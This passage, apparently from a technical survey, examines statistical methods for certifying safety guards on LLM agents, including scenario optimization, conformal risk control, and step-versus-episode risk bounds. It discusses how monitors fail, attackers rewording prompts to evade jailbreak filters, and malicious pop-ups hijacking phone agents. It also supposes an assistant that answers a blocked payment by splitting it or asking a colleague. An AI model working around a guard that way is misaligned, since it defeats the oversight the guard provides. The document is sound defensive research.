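For the three-weight guard, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound requires 1,905 episodes. A guard fixed in advance would require 1,375, so tuning the weights on the test data adds 530 episodes. Ten weights would require 3,260. The sample size again grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so certifying three weights at ε = 0.001 takes about 19,100 episodes.

Simpler formulas require more episodes. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), which is easy to calculate by hand but requires 3,364 episodes for the guard, 77% more than the exact sum.

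A single unusual episode can make a guard too strict. If all three monitors score an unsafe payment as almost ordinary, the weights have to be very large to catch it, and the guard will then flag many harmless payments. The developers may prefer to discard a few such cases and accept that the guard may miss them. Discarding r cases after seeing the data gives the developers more freedom to choose, so they need a larger sample to keep the same guarantee.

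The older bound for discarding replaces d − 1 with r + d − 1 as the upper limit of the sum and multiplies the result by C(r + d − 1, r). It also requires the final solution to violate every discarded constraint. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) removes both the multiplier and this requirement, provided that the developers discard cases in batches of d. The developers solve the program, remove its support constraints, solve again, and repeat. If a solution has fewer than d support constraints, they fill the batch using an ordering fixed in advance. The table gives the sample sizes for three weights, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

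| Cases discarded | Older bound | Bound of Romao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,905 | 1,905 |
| 3 | 2,811 | 2,532 |
| 30 | about 7,840 | about 6,760 |

Romao and colleagues prove that their bound is tight, meaning that some programs meet it exactly. Their proof assumes non-degeneracy, which means that solving the program with only its support constraints always gives the original solution. They call this assumption relatively mild for convex programs, but an agent's monitors can easily violate it. Suppose the monitors give whole-number scores out of ten and two unsafe payments get identical scores. Removing either one leaves the weights unchanged, so neither is a support constraint, but removing both may change the weights. *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* (Berger, 2025) gives bounds that do not need the assumption. If three cases are always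 enough to reproduce the solution, its bound for a three-weight guard with nothing discarded requires 2,282 episodes, whether or not the program is convex.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate bounds the joint probability that an episode is unsafe and the guard fails to flag it. This differs from the guard's miss rate, the share of unsafe episodes that it fails to flag. If 5% of the assistant's episodes are unsafe, a 1% limit on the joint probability allows the guard to miss one unsafe episode in five. If only 0.5% of episodes were unsafe, a guard with all its weights at zero would meet the 1% limit without flagging anything.

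A certificate shows that a guard is useful only if ε is well below the unsafe rate without the guard. To certify a miss rate of at most 1%, the developers would need a sample of 1,905 episodes, all of them unsafe. At an unsafe rate of 5%, they would have to run about 38,100 episodes to collect that sample.

The joint probability is still more relevant for deciding whether to deploy the assistant, because it limits how often an unsafe payment gets through. It does not limit false alarms, which the cost function only discourages, so the developers would have to measure those on harmless payments they did not use to choose the weights.

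### Counting support constraints afterwards

The Campi-Garatti bound charges for every decision variable, even if most of them make no difference. A guard with 100 weights and 1,905 episodes gets a limit of about 8%, although a handful of episodes may determine all 100. Wait-and-judge bounds use the number of episodes that actually mattered. The developers solve the program first, then count the smallest set of k cases that reproduces the solution and includes any case the solution violates. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a software toolbox for convex scenario programs, use the limit ε(k) = 1 − t, where t solves

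C(n, k) t^(n−k) = (δ/n) Σ C(i, k) t^(i−k), summing over i from k to n − 1.

This version does not require non-degeneracy. With 1,905 episodes and δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 0.87% for k = 0, 1.03% for k = 1 and 1.30% for k = 3. If three episodes determine all 100 weights, the limit falls from about 8% to 1.30%.

For the guard with only three weights, the original bound of 1% is tighter than the wait-and-judge bound of 1.30%, obtained by counting the support cases afterwards. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) points out that observing a given number of support cases is not equivalent to solving a problem of that dimension. The wait-and-judge bound has to allow for every possible count. The developers also have to choose between the bounds before they see the count, or split δ between them.

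Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, prove that the equation gives the best possible limit for methods with the "preference" property, which means that dropping cases outside the selected set never changes the selection. They construct a simple example, using sorted, uniformly distributed numbers, in which the probability that the bound is false comes as close to δ as desired. A tighter limit would therefore have to use more information about the guard or the distribution.

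### Rules that are not convex

Many guards block an action when any one of several monitors fires. This rule isn't convex in its thresholds. Suppose each of two monitors scores payments from 1 to 10 and fires when its score reaches its threshold, and an unsafe payment scores 3 on both. Thresholds of 3 and 11 catch it, as do 11 and 3, but their midpoint, 7 and 7, misses it.

The limit on support constraints also disappears. Suppose ten unsafe payments score (1, 10), (2, 9) and so on to (10, 1), and the developers want to maximize the sum of the two thresholds to reduce false alarms. With thresholds no higher than 11, the best sum is 12. Removing any one payment raises it to 13, so all ten are support constraints, although there are only two thresholds to set. A finer scale would allow as many support constraints as there are scores.

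*A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample of this kind from control engineering. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) reports that researchers long considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems, partly for this reason and partly because such problems are often degenerate and hard to solve to the optimum. Wait-and-judge bounds can still handle them, but counting the support constraints takes more care. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that a constraint can belong to the support set even if the solution satisfies it with room to spare. With thresholds of 6 and 6, for example, the payment that scores (1, 10) is far above the second threshold, but removing it changes the best solution.

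The developers can easily keep the any-monitor rule by putting the monitors on a common scale before the test and tuning a single threshold on the highest score. The program then has one variable and needs only 1,375 episodes, though this gives up some flexibility.

Guards that consist of a prompt or a neural network are harder because nobody has a useful value of d for a paragraph of instructions. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the number of possible prompts is so large that standard bounds can become vacuous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000²⁰⁰ possible 200-token prompts, and a bound that covers all of them would need about 230,000 episodes for ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Choosing from 20 prompts written before the test takes only 1,673 episodes, because dividing δ by 20 is enough. Dividing by 20 doesn't work if a person or model writes the later prompts after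 reading how the earlier ones failed.

### Sample compression

Sample compression offers a way to certify guards of this kind. An algorithm compresses its data if it would produce the same output from a small subset of the cases. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986, and a scenario program with few support constraints is one example. Paccagnan and colleagues' method, Pick-to-Learn, makes any learning algorithm compress its data. To tune a guard's prompt, it would work as follows:

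1. Start with an initial prompt and apply the guard to every sampled episode.
2. Find the unsafe episode that the guard misses by the widest margin and add it to a training set.
3. Write a new prompt using only the training set.
4. Repeat until the guard misses no unsafe episode outside the training set.

In the wait-and-judge equation, k is the final size of the training set. If the procedure stops after using 12 of 1,905 episodes, the limit is 2.2%, regardless of the prompt's length. The method needs a score for how badly the guard fails, and the procedure that writes the prompts must not see episodes outside the training set. That procedure must also return the same prompt whenever it is given the same training set, which can be difficult with a hosted language model. If the guard is a neural network, its training loss can serve as the score. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes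 a version of Pick-to-Learn that adds the example with the largest loss to the training set each round and retrains the model, until the model makes no errors on the remaining examples.

### When a guard can be learned at all

Some ways of choosing a guard never lead to a low violation probability, however many episodes the developers collect. For example, a guard that stores every unsafe email in the sample and flags only exact copies satisfies every sampled constraint, but it will miss all new attacks if each one is worded differently.

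Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, ask what separates such methods from useful ones. They call a method PAC (probably approximately correct) if, for any ε and δ, some sample size is large enough for every distribution. Compression to a fixed number of cases was already known to be sufficient, as was a finite VC dimension, which means that the guards the method can produce cannot sort arbitrarily large sets of cases in every possible way.

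Berger and Jungers prove that neither condition is necessary. One counterexample is a convex program with two variables, which the Campi-Garatti bound covers even though the program's VC dimension is infinite. In another, each case forbids one whole number, and the method outputs one more than the sum of all the numbers in its sample. No fixed number of cases can reproduce that sum, but each output violates only one possible constraint, so the VC dimension is 1 and the method is PAC.

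A guard that fails one of the two conditions may therefore still be certifiable, unlike in ordinary yes-or-no classification, where both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Berger and Jungers also introduce the dVC dimension, which must be finite for any PAC method, although a finite value does not guarantee that a method is PAC.

### When blocking an action changes the episode

All these bounds assume that the sampled cases come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the design. In the control problems that Paccagnan and colleagues study, a case is often a sequence of random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, which the controller can't influence. But an agent's episode depends on the guard. If the guard refuses a payment of $9,000, the assistant may try two payments of $4,500 or email a colleague to ask for the transfer. The episodes the developers recorded without the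 guard contain no such attempts.

The certificate from those recordings is still true, but it describes the unguarded assistant. It limits how often that assistant makes an unsafe payment that the guard would have failed to flag. The same bound applies to the guarded assistant if the developers end the episode as soon as the guard flags a payment, as long as the guard doesn't affect the assistant in any other way. Given the same random draws, the guarded and unguarded runs are then identical up to the first flag, where the guarded run stops. A guarded run can therefore contain an unsafe payment only if the unguarded run contained the same one and the guard failed to flag it.

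The drawback is that every false alarm ends a task. If the guard flags a harmless payment in 5% of episodes, an office that runs the assistant 10,000 times a month has to finish about 500 tasks some other way. If an employee approves the payment and lets the assistant continue, the certificate again does not cover the rest of the episode.

The other remedy is to treat the task and the random seeds as the case, and to rerun all the cases under each guard setting. The cases then don't depend on the guard, and the developers can see how the assistant reacts to being blocked. Those reactions can be arbitrary, so the outcome is generally not convex in the guard's settings, and the Campi-Garatti bound no longer applies. The developers can still choose from a fixed list of settings, which takes 33,460 runs for 20 settings and 1,673 cases. The seeds don't have to reproduce each run exactly, because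 the bound for a fixed list requires only independent episodes within each setting. Pick-to-Learn does require a given guard to always have the same result on a given case, and all the cases would have to be rerun every time the guard changed.

For an agent that runs in a sandbox, a fresh test is usually the better choice. The developers can tune the guard however they like, freeze it and run 1,375 new episodes with the guard switched on. If none is unsafe, they get the same 1% bound at the same confidence. This bound doesn't assume convexity, and it accounts for the assistant's reactions to the guard. Scenario optimization seems more useful where unguarded episodes are scarce or expensive and a block can end the run. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the two approaches, using both the number of support constraints and the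 results of fresh trials.

### Applications to language models

As of December 2026, no published work appears to use scenario optimization to set a guard on a language model agent's actions. Baheri and Wei certify tool-using agents but build their guard from an estimated model of the environment. In neighbouring fields, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses scenario optimization to find regions from which a learned control policy is unlikely to break its safety constraints, and *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses it to bound a policy's risk in environments it has not encountered.

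The closest application is a filter for jailbreak prompts. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies designs that change the data they are later applied to, as when a filter leads attackers to reword their requests. The method deploys a filter, samples the prompts that arrive, solves a scenario program to get a new filter, and repeats. Zhu and Han prove that the filters converge to one that is optimal for the prompts that arrive when it is deployed, provided that the distribution of prompts responds only weakly and smoothly to changes in the filter.

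Each round's certificate applies to the new filter on prompts that the previous filter attracted. Under the smoothness assumption, the violation probability on the prompts the new filter attracts is at most ε + L‖x′ − x‖, where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two filters' settings and L measures how strongly attackers respond. The extra term vanishes as the filters converge, but until then the developers need a value for L, which is unknown for real attackers.

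Zhu and Han demonstrate the method with a linear filter and simulated attackers, and the filter converges after a few rounds. However, the attackers' objective in the paper appears to have the wrong sign, because maximising it makes malicious prompts easier for the filter to recognise. If the simulation used the same formula, its convergence is little evidence of how the filter would behave against attackers trying to evade it.

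## Conformal calibration of an agent's actions

Many guards reduce each proposed action to a single number. For example, a model takes a proposed payment and the emails behind it and returns a risk score from 0 to 1, and the guard allows the payment if the score is no higher than a threshold. Developers then only have to set the threshold. Conformal methods set it by ranking the scores of labelled examples, which can be single actions instead of whole episodes. These methods assume nothing about how the model computes its scores, so the model can be a neural network of any size.

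### Ranking the scores

Suppose the office assistant's developers first want to limit false alarms, so that the guard blocks at most 1% of harmless payments. Split conformal prediction gets its name from splitting the data into a part for training the scoring model and a part for calibrating the threshold. It has four steps:

1. Train the scoring model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n harmless payments that played no part in the training, and score each one.
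3. Sort the scores and set the threshold at the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Block any new payment that scores above the threshold.

With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 990.99. The threshold is therefore the 991st smallest score, and nine calibration payments have scores above it.

We can check the guarantee by adding one new harmless payment to the 1,000. If all 1,001 are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new payment is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The guard blocks it only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has probability 10/1,001, just under 1%. The formula uses n + 1 because the new payment takes up a place too.

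In general, the probability of a block is at most α and, without ties, at least α − 1/(n + 1). Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proves both bounds and notes that ties affect only the lower one. If many payments share the same score, the guard may block far fewer than 1% of harmless payments, but on average it never blocks more than 1%.

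The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even for a useless model. A model that scored payments at random would still block 1% of harmless payments, but only 1% of unsafe ones.

To limit the guard's miss rate, the developers could calibrate on unsafe payments instead and reverse the ranking. Limiting the miss rate to 1% would take at least 99 unsafe payments.

### Limiting the harm that gets through

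Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues proposed in 2022, uses safe and unsafe cases together. Each calibration payment has a loss Lᵢ(τ), which is 1 if the payment is unsafe and scores at most τ, so that the guard would let it through, and 0 otherwise. Raising τ can only increase the losses. The developers choose the largest threshold τ at which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

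The expected loss on the next payment is then at most α. The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the case where the next payment is unsafe and gets through. With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine of the unsafe payments in the calibration set.

To see why this works, suppose the developers also knew the next payment's score and label, and chose a threshold τ′ by requiring the average loss over all n + 1 payments to be at most α. The next payment adds at most 1 to the total, so τ can't be higher than τ′, and its loss at τ can't exceed its loss at τ′. Because the payments are exchangeable and τ′ depends on all n + 1 of them in the same way, the next payment's expected loss at τ′ equals the expected average over all of them, which is at most α. The argument works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never falls as τ rises, such as the share of the company's balance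 that a payment puts at risk.

Like the scenario certificate, the bound limits the joint probability that a proposed payment is unsafe and the guard allows it. If 5% of proposed payments are unsafe, a guard with random scores can meet a 1% limit by blocking 80% of all payments, but 5% of the payments it allows are still unsafe.

The left-hand side of the inequality is 1/(n + 1) even if no calibration payment is unsafe. If α is smaller, no threshold satisfies the inequality and the guard has to block everything. A level of 10⁻⁴ therefore needs at least 9,999 labelled payments. Split conformal prediction has the same limit. Mouzouni had only 82 calibration problems for one programming benchmark, too few for a level of 1%, because 1/83 is about 1.2%.

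### What one calibration set guarantees

Both results are marginal guarantees, which average over calibration sets. O'Sullivan and colleagues show how much the error rate varies from one set to another by writing the choice of threshold as a scenario program. If R₁, …, Rₙ are the calibration scores, the threshold is the solution of

minimise R
subject to Rᵢ ≤ R for every score except the r highest.

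This program has one variable and r discarded cases, and every discarded score lies above the final threshold. Under these conditions the bound of Romao and colleagues for discarded constraints becomes an equality. Let V be the true error rate, meaning the probability that a new score exceeds the threshold. For independent scores without ties,

Pr(V > ε) = Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), summing over i from 0 to r.

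Equivalently, V follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r, and its average is (r + 1)/(n + 1).

With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, r is 9 and V follows Beta(10, 991). The average error rate is 1%, matching the guarantee, but about 46% of calibration sets give a true rate above 1%, and about 5% give a rate above roughly 1.6%. Developers who want 95% confidence that the rate for their own calibration set is at most 1% can discard four scores instead of nine. The average error rate is then about 0.5%, and 5% of sets give a rate above 0.91%.

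The sum is the Clopper-Pearson formula for r failures. A team that tunes a single threshold therefore gets the same limit as a team whose guard was fixed in advance and failed r times. This requires the team to fix r before seeing the scores. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that Lin and Bansal, who had earlier tried to connect the two methods, chose the number of discarded cases after seeing the samples and so cannot use the bound.

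The exact formula is also much better for small error rates than the usual correction, which tightens the level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, that correction is 3.9 percentage points, so it can't certify a 1% limit. It would need about 15,000 scores to allow any threshold at that limit.

In the worst case, conformal risk control with a yes-or-no loss follows the same distribution. In the example with 1,000 payments, the tenth-lowest score among the unsafe payments caps the threshold, just as the tenth-highest score sets it in the false-alarm example. At the minimum sample size, the guarantee for a single calibration set is weak. With 9,999 payments and a level of 10⁻⁴, as many as 37 sets in 100 could give a true rate above 10⁻⁴. This weaker guarantee is why the conformal minimum is only a third of the 29,956 clean episodes that a 95% certificate requires.

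### Using calibration only to measure

Mouzouni uses conformal calibration to summarise how reliably a language model answers questions. He asks the model each question ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by frequency. A question's score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. The "reliability level" is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by one more than the total number of calibration questions. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano, an older model, on a test of general knowledge to 96.8% for GPT-4.1, also an older model, on a test of common misconceptions.

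The reliability level is almost the same as ordinary accuracy, and Mouzouni describes it as an estimate, not a lower bound. In the paper's calculations, it overstates the true accuracy of the most frequent answer in 40% to 47% of calibration sets. The certificate is instead a Clopper-Pearson lower bound, which was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the estimate.

The average is over separate single-turn questions, so there are no steps within an episode to consider. The ten answers to a question produce a single score and can depend on one another in any way. The method doesn't block actions, but it can add a flag warning that the right answer may not be among those sampled. With a 90% target, GPT-4.1 needed its two top-ranked entries on three of the five benchmarks. If all ten answers agree, the second entry is the flag, so the method flags every unanimous question, including those the model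 gets right. It flagged 72% to 90% of questions on those benchmarks, so the flag is nearly useless for identifying doubtful ones.

The paper also shows a risk of labeling calibration data with a language model. A judge that evaluated each answer once, without the correct answer for reference, approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark. A threshold calibrated on such labels would limit only the errors the judge detects.

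In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang try to put an upper limit on how often an agent's output is unsafe, again without blocking anything. They compare a conformal limit with one from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages.

| Agent | Observed unsafe rate | Conformal limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 14.2% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Web browsing | 8.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |

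The conformal limits can't have come from the paper's formula, which takes the 95th percentile of individual outcomes that are all 0 or 1. More than 5% of the outputs were unsafe, so the 95th percentile is 1, which gives no information about the average rate. The coding limit also looks too low. With 170 unsafe outputs in 1,200, the Clopper-Pearson limit is about 16%, and the paper's own Hoeffding formula gives 18.1%.

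The averages are over generated programs and browsing cases, and programs that merely fail to compile count as unsafe. Zhang and Kang note that tool calls in a browsing session are correlated, but they apply the ordinary conformal method, which treats the cases as exchangeable. They also test a version that recalibrates on a sliding window of recent cases, and claim only approximate validity for it. These results give little evidence that conformal limits on an agent's unsafe rate are tighter than binomial ones.

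### A guard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, April 2026) uses conformal risk control to block actions of agents that tap, type and swipe on a phone. A survey by Dantas and colleagues, published that August, still lists monitors calibrated by conformal prediction as a direction for future research, although *CORA* came out before the survey's main search ended on 29 May. A check of the survey's screening found 11 relevant papers missing from its collection.

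For each proposed action, a vision-language model called the Guardian reads the screenshot, the user's goal and the recent history, and scores the action's risk. The phone carries out the action if the score is at or below the calibrated threshold. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user for confirmation or have the agent reconsider. Both models receive the user's original goal separately from the on-screen text, which they treat as untrusted. This feature, called Goal-Lock, is meant to stop a malicious pop-up from changing the task.

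The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the system executes it automatically, and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues give a short proof that the expected loss is at most α. The proof leaves out the comparison with τ′ and treats the threshold as if it didn't depend on which action is new, but the result is correct. The theorem bounds the average loss over all proposed actions, including those the Guardian blocks. This is weaker than their claim that setting α to 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of those executed.

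The table gives results on 1,075 held-out steps with a target of 5%. Both percentages are shares of all proposed steps.

| Guard | Steps executed | Harmful steps executed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 85.77% | 0.56% |
| Fixed threshold of 0.9 | 89.02% | 1.86% |
| Calibrated threshold of 0.952 | 89.95% | 2.42% |
| Calibrated threshold, then Diagnostician | 93.30% | 5.67% |
| Calibrated threshold, then simple rules | 96.56% | 8.84% |

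The calibrated guard met its target and passed about 10% of steps to the Diagnostician. However, all the fixed thresholds that Feng and colleagues tried also met the target, with less harm. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.9, the calibrated threshold raised the share of steps executed by less than one percentage point. Unlike a hand-picked threshold, calibration gives a reason, before anyone tests the guard, to expect it to meet the target.

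The 5% target led to only 2.42% harm, which is odd because with about 1,000 calibration steps and well-spread scores, the result should be close to 5%. This may be because many harmful actions had nearly the same high score, so the next higher threshold would have let them all through at once.

The Diagnostician raised harm to 5.67%, slightly above the target. The excess is small enough to be chance, but the conformal bound doesn't cover this step because it applies only to actions that the Guardian lets through. If the rows describe the same 1,075 steps, the Diagnostician released about 36 of the 108 blocked actions, and about 35 of those were harmful. A component meant to reduce unnecessary interruptions seems to have reversed many of the Guardian's correct blocks. To get a bound on the complete system, the developers would have to calibrate on its final decisions. The bound would also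 require that raising the threshold never makes those decisions safer.

Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on 150 harmful phone tasks written separately from the calibration data, so the conformal bound does not apply to them. CORA executed harmful actions on 4.37% of steps, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, the agent it guards, running without the guard. CORA executed a much larger share of steps, 79.8% against 44.4%, and a smaller share of its executed steps were harmful, 5.34% against 6.42%. Feng and colleagues call the share of executed steps a "goal achievement rate", but it doesn't measure whether the agent completed anything.

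Some of the comparisons are hard to interpret. With a gate that blocked actions containing suspicious keywords, the agent's harm rate was 24.37%, nearly seven times its rate without the gate. Blocking can't increase harm on a fixed set of proposed actions, so either the blocks led the agent into worse behaviour or the tests scored different steps. A language model judged which actions were harmful, and for two of the three kinds of harm it was instructed to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient, which probably lowered the measured rates.

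The guard rarely interrupted ordinary work. The system consulted the Diagnostician on 19.23% of steps in the harmful tasks but 0.42% of steps in 150 matched harmless tasks. On 20 harmless tasks from another benchmark, the guarded agent completed eight and the unguarded agent six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Steps from the same episode

CORA's bound treats individual steps as exchangeable, including steps from the same episode. Feng and colleagues put all episodes built from the same task template in the same part of the data. This keeps near-copies of calibration steps out of the test set, but steps in one episode still depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable with a step from a new episode.

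This is the same problem as with repeated runs of one email. If 1,000 calibration steps come from 50 episodes, and on average one episode in 50 involves an app where the risk scores are badly wrong, there is a 36% chance that no calibration step comes from that app. The extra 1 in the conformal formula allows for only one unseen step, which is too few when the system next runs a whole unseen episode.

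Drawing one step at random from each episode would restore exchangeability. The developers would then need 1,000 episodes for 1,000 calibration cases, and the bound would apply to a random step of a random episode. Opoku and Banahene instead compute one loss for each whole episode.

Feng and colleagues recorded their training and calibration steps by running agents with fixed policies, so their method has the same problem as scenario optimization when blocking an action changes what the agent does next. They offer a version that gives more weight to calibration steps from the apps a user runs, but don't claim it restores the full guarantee.

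### Acting only when every possibility is safe

*SafeCommit* applies conformal calibration to the agent's beliefs about its situation, not to a risk score for the action. Suppose the office assistant has stored a supplier's bank details from last year. The details may still be correct, the supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have planted the record. Each possibility is a "world", and paying the invoice is safe only in the first.

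The system scores each world by how poorly it fits the evidence, such as the age and source of the record. It discards worlds that score above a threshold and acts only if the action is safe in every world that remains. The developers set the threshold using n past cases in which they know the true world, taking the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the true worlds' scores. The system then keeps the true world with probability at least 1 − α. It can take an unsafe action only if it has discarded the true world, so the probability of an unsafe action is at most α.

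This assumes that the true world was on the list to begin with. If the system fails to list it with probability β, the limit becomes

β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

More calibration data can't reduce β. If nobody thought of the planted record, no threshold can make up for that omission. Someone also has to decide correctly which actions are safe in each world.

If no action is safe in every remaining world, the system can run a low-risk check, such as looking up the supplier in the company register, and discard the worlds that the result rules out. It picks the check expected to remove the most obstacles to acting relative to the resources it uses. If no check is worthwhile, it defers, asks a person or gives up.

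The evaluation used a simulator, with three to six worlds and three possible actions per episode. Each of ten repetitions had 2,000 calibration episodes and 4,000 test episodes, with α set to 5%. "Fell back" means that the system ended an episode without acting.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Fell back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 0% | 58.8% |
| One random check, then act | 4.8% | 0% | 95.2% |
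| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 52.8% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 0% | 97.4% |

Calibration alone made the system safe mainly by stopping it in more than half the episodes. Adding checks recovered almost all of the lost work, with an average of 0.55 checks per episode. One random check did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from checking anything. When the simulator left the true world off the list in 10.1% of episodes, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, still below the 15.1% limit.

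The simulated checks always returned the truth, so they could never eliminate the true world. A real company register may be out of date, and a wrong answer could eliminate the true world after calibration had kept it. The α limit requires the true world to remain until the final decision, so the developers would have to calibrate with checks as unreliable as the real ones.

The paper's software also departs from the rule for very small α. When the formula gives a rank above n, the software uses the largest calibration score instead of keeping every world. With 2,000 calibration episodes, the system would therefore have no guarantee for α below about 0.05%, but it would still approve actions. None of the reported tests used an α that low.

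Each simulated episode ends in one decision, so the average is over episodes and dependence between steps is not a problem. A real assistant may pay several invoices and send several emails in one episode, and each action changes what it remembers. *SafeCommit* notes that calibrating each step does not automatically give a tight guarantee for the whole task, and suggests dividing a total risk budget among the actions.

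## From single steps to whole episodes

*SafeCommit* suggests dividing a risk budget among an agent's actions. This relies on the union bound, by which the probability that at least one step in an episode is unsafe is at most the sum of the steps' separate probabilities. If the office assistant takes 200 steps per episode and each is unsafe with probability at most 10⁻⁴, up to 2% of episodes can be unsafe. An office that runs 10,000 episodes a month could then have 200 unsafe ones.

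### Adding the risks

The union bound holds however the steps depend on each other, but it can be very loose. If no episode ever contains two unsafe steps, the 2% bound is exact. If the unsafe steps all fall in the same few episodes, the true rate could be as low as 0.01%. We can't determine which case applies from the step rates alone.

Certifying an episode through the bound also takes many more trials than testing whole episodes. To keep the episode rate below 0.1%, each of the 200 steps can be unsafe at most five times in a million. Certifying that for one step at 95% confidence takes about 600,000 clean trials of that step. For all 200 step certificates to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs about 1.7 million. In contrast, 2,995 clean episodes certify the 0.1% limit directly.

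### Multiplying the chances of safety

If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is the product of their separate chances. For 200 steps, each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of being unsafe, this gives an unsafe rate of 1.98%, compared with 2% from the union bound. The difference is larger when failures are common. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* that a conversation with a 95% chance of safety per turn stays safe with probability 0.60 over 10 turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50. The union bound on the failure rate already reaches 100% at 20 turns.

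Multiplying the success probabilities of the individual steps does not generally give the probability that the whole episode succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an agent must complete two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If one coin toss decides both steps, the agent succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds only when the first fails, the agent never succeeds. The product is one quarter in both cases.

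A weaker condition than independence is enough. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calls it a survival-conditional guarantee:

Pr(step k is unsafe | all earlier steps were safe) ≤ αₖ.

By the chain rule of probability, the whole episode is then safe with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_K). Ordinary conformal calibration doesn't provide this guarantee, because it averages over all episodes, including those that have already gone wrong. Suppose two payments are each unsafe in 5% of episodes, but never in the same one. Then 10% of episodes contain an unsafe payment, which is more than the 9.75% that the product allows, because the second payment is unsafe in 5.26% of the episodes whose first payment was safe.

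Liu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the conversation has a minimum chance of staying safe at each turn, from any safe state and whatever the user does next. The product of these minimum chances is then the best possible bound without further assumptions, because some systems, such as one that forgets everything between turns, meet it exactly. A model of the environment can also supply conditional limits, if its states record everything that matters.

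Whether the steps' failures cluster makes a great difference when they are rare. Let p be the probability that a step is safe, R the probability that all earlier steps were safe, and ρ the correlation between these two events. Lin and colleagues show that among episodes that have been safe so far, the step is safe with probability

p + ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R).

For a step with an unsafe rate of 10⁻⁴ and R = 99%, a correlation of 0.05 halves the unsafe rate. A correlation this weak would be hard to detect in a small sample of episodes.

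Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and found it was positive for both models they tested. Multiplying the step rates understated the chance of an error-free run at all but the shortest lengths. In chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. These were ordinary task errors, so they are only indirect evidence about unsafe actions. If unsafe actions cluster in the same way, the union bound overstates an agent's risk.

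The formulas assume that one failed step makes the whole episode a failure. This assumption is often wrong for task success, because agents can retry a failed tool call. It fits safety better, since an episode with an unsafe payment remains unsafe whatever the agent does afterwards.

### One sample per episode

The main alternative is to count each episode as one sample rather than combine step rates, so dependence between steps no longer matters.

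Counting each episode as one observation makes the sample much smaller. With 200 steps per episode, the judge has to examine 600,000 actions to produce 3,000 observations. Conformal risk control at a level of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled episodes, whereas 999 labelled steps would be enough for a guarantee about single steps. Labelling whole episodes takes little effort if a program can check payments against a list, but a great deal if people have to read every transcript.

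A guard calibrated on episodes can still act on single steps. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) uses the fact that all the scores in an episode are below a threshold exactly when the highest one is. To limit false alarms, the office developers could collect harmless episodes, keep only the highest risk score from each, and set the threshold by the usual ranking. The guard would then interrupt at most a share α of harmless episodes on average, however many payments they contain.

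To limit harm, the developers would keep the lowest score among each episode's unsafe payments, since the payment with that score is the hardest to catch. Conformal risk control then works as before, with episodes in place of payments. As with scenario optimization, the bound also holds for the guarded assistant if the episode ends at the first blocked payment.

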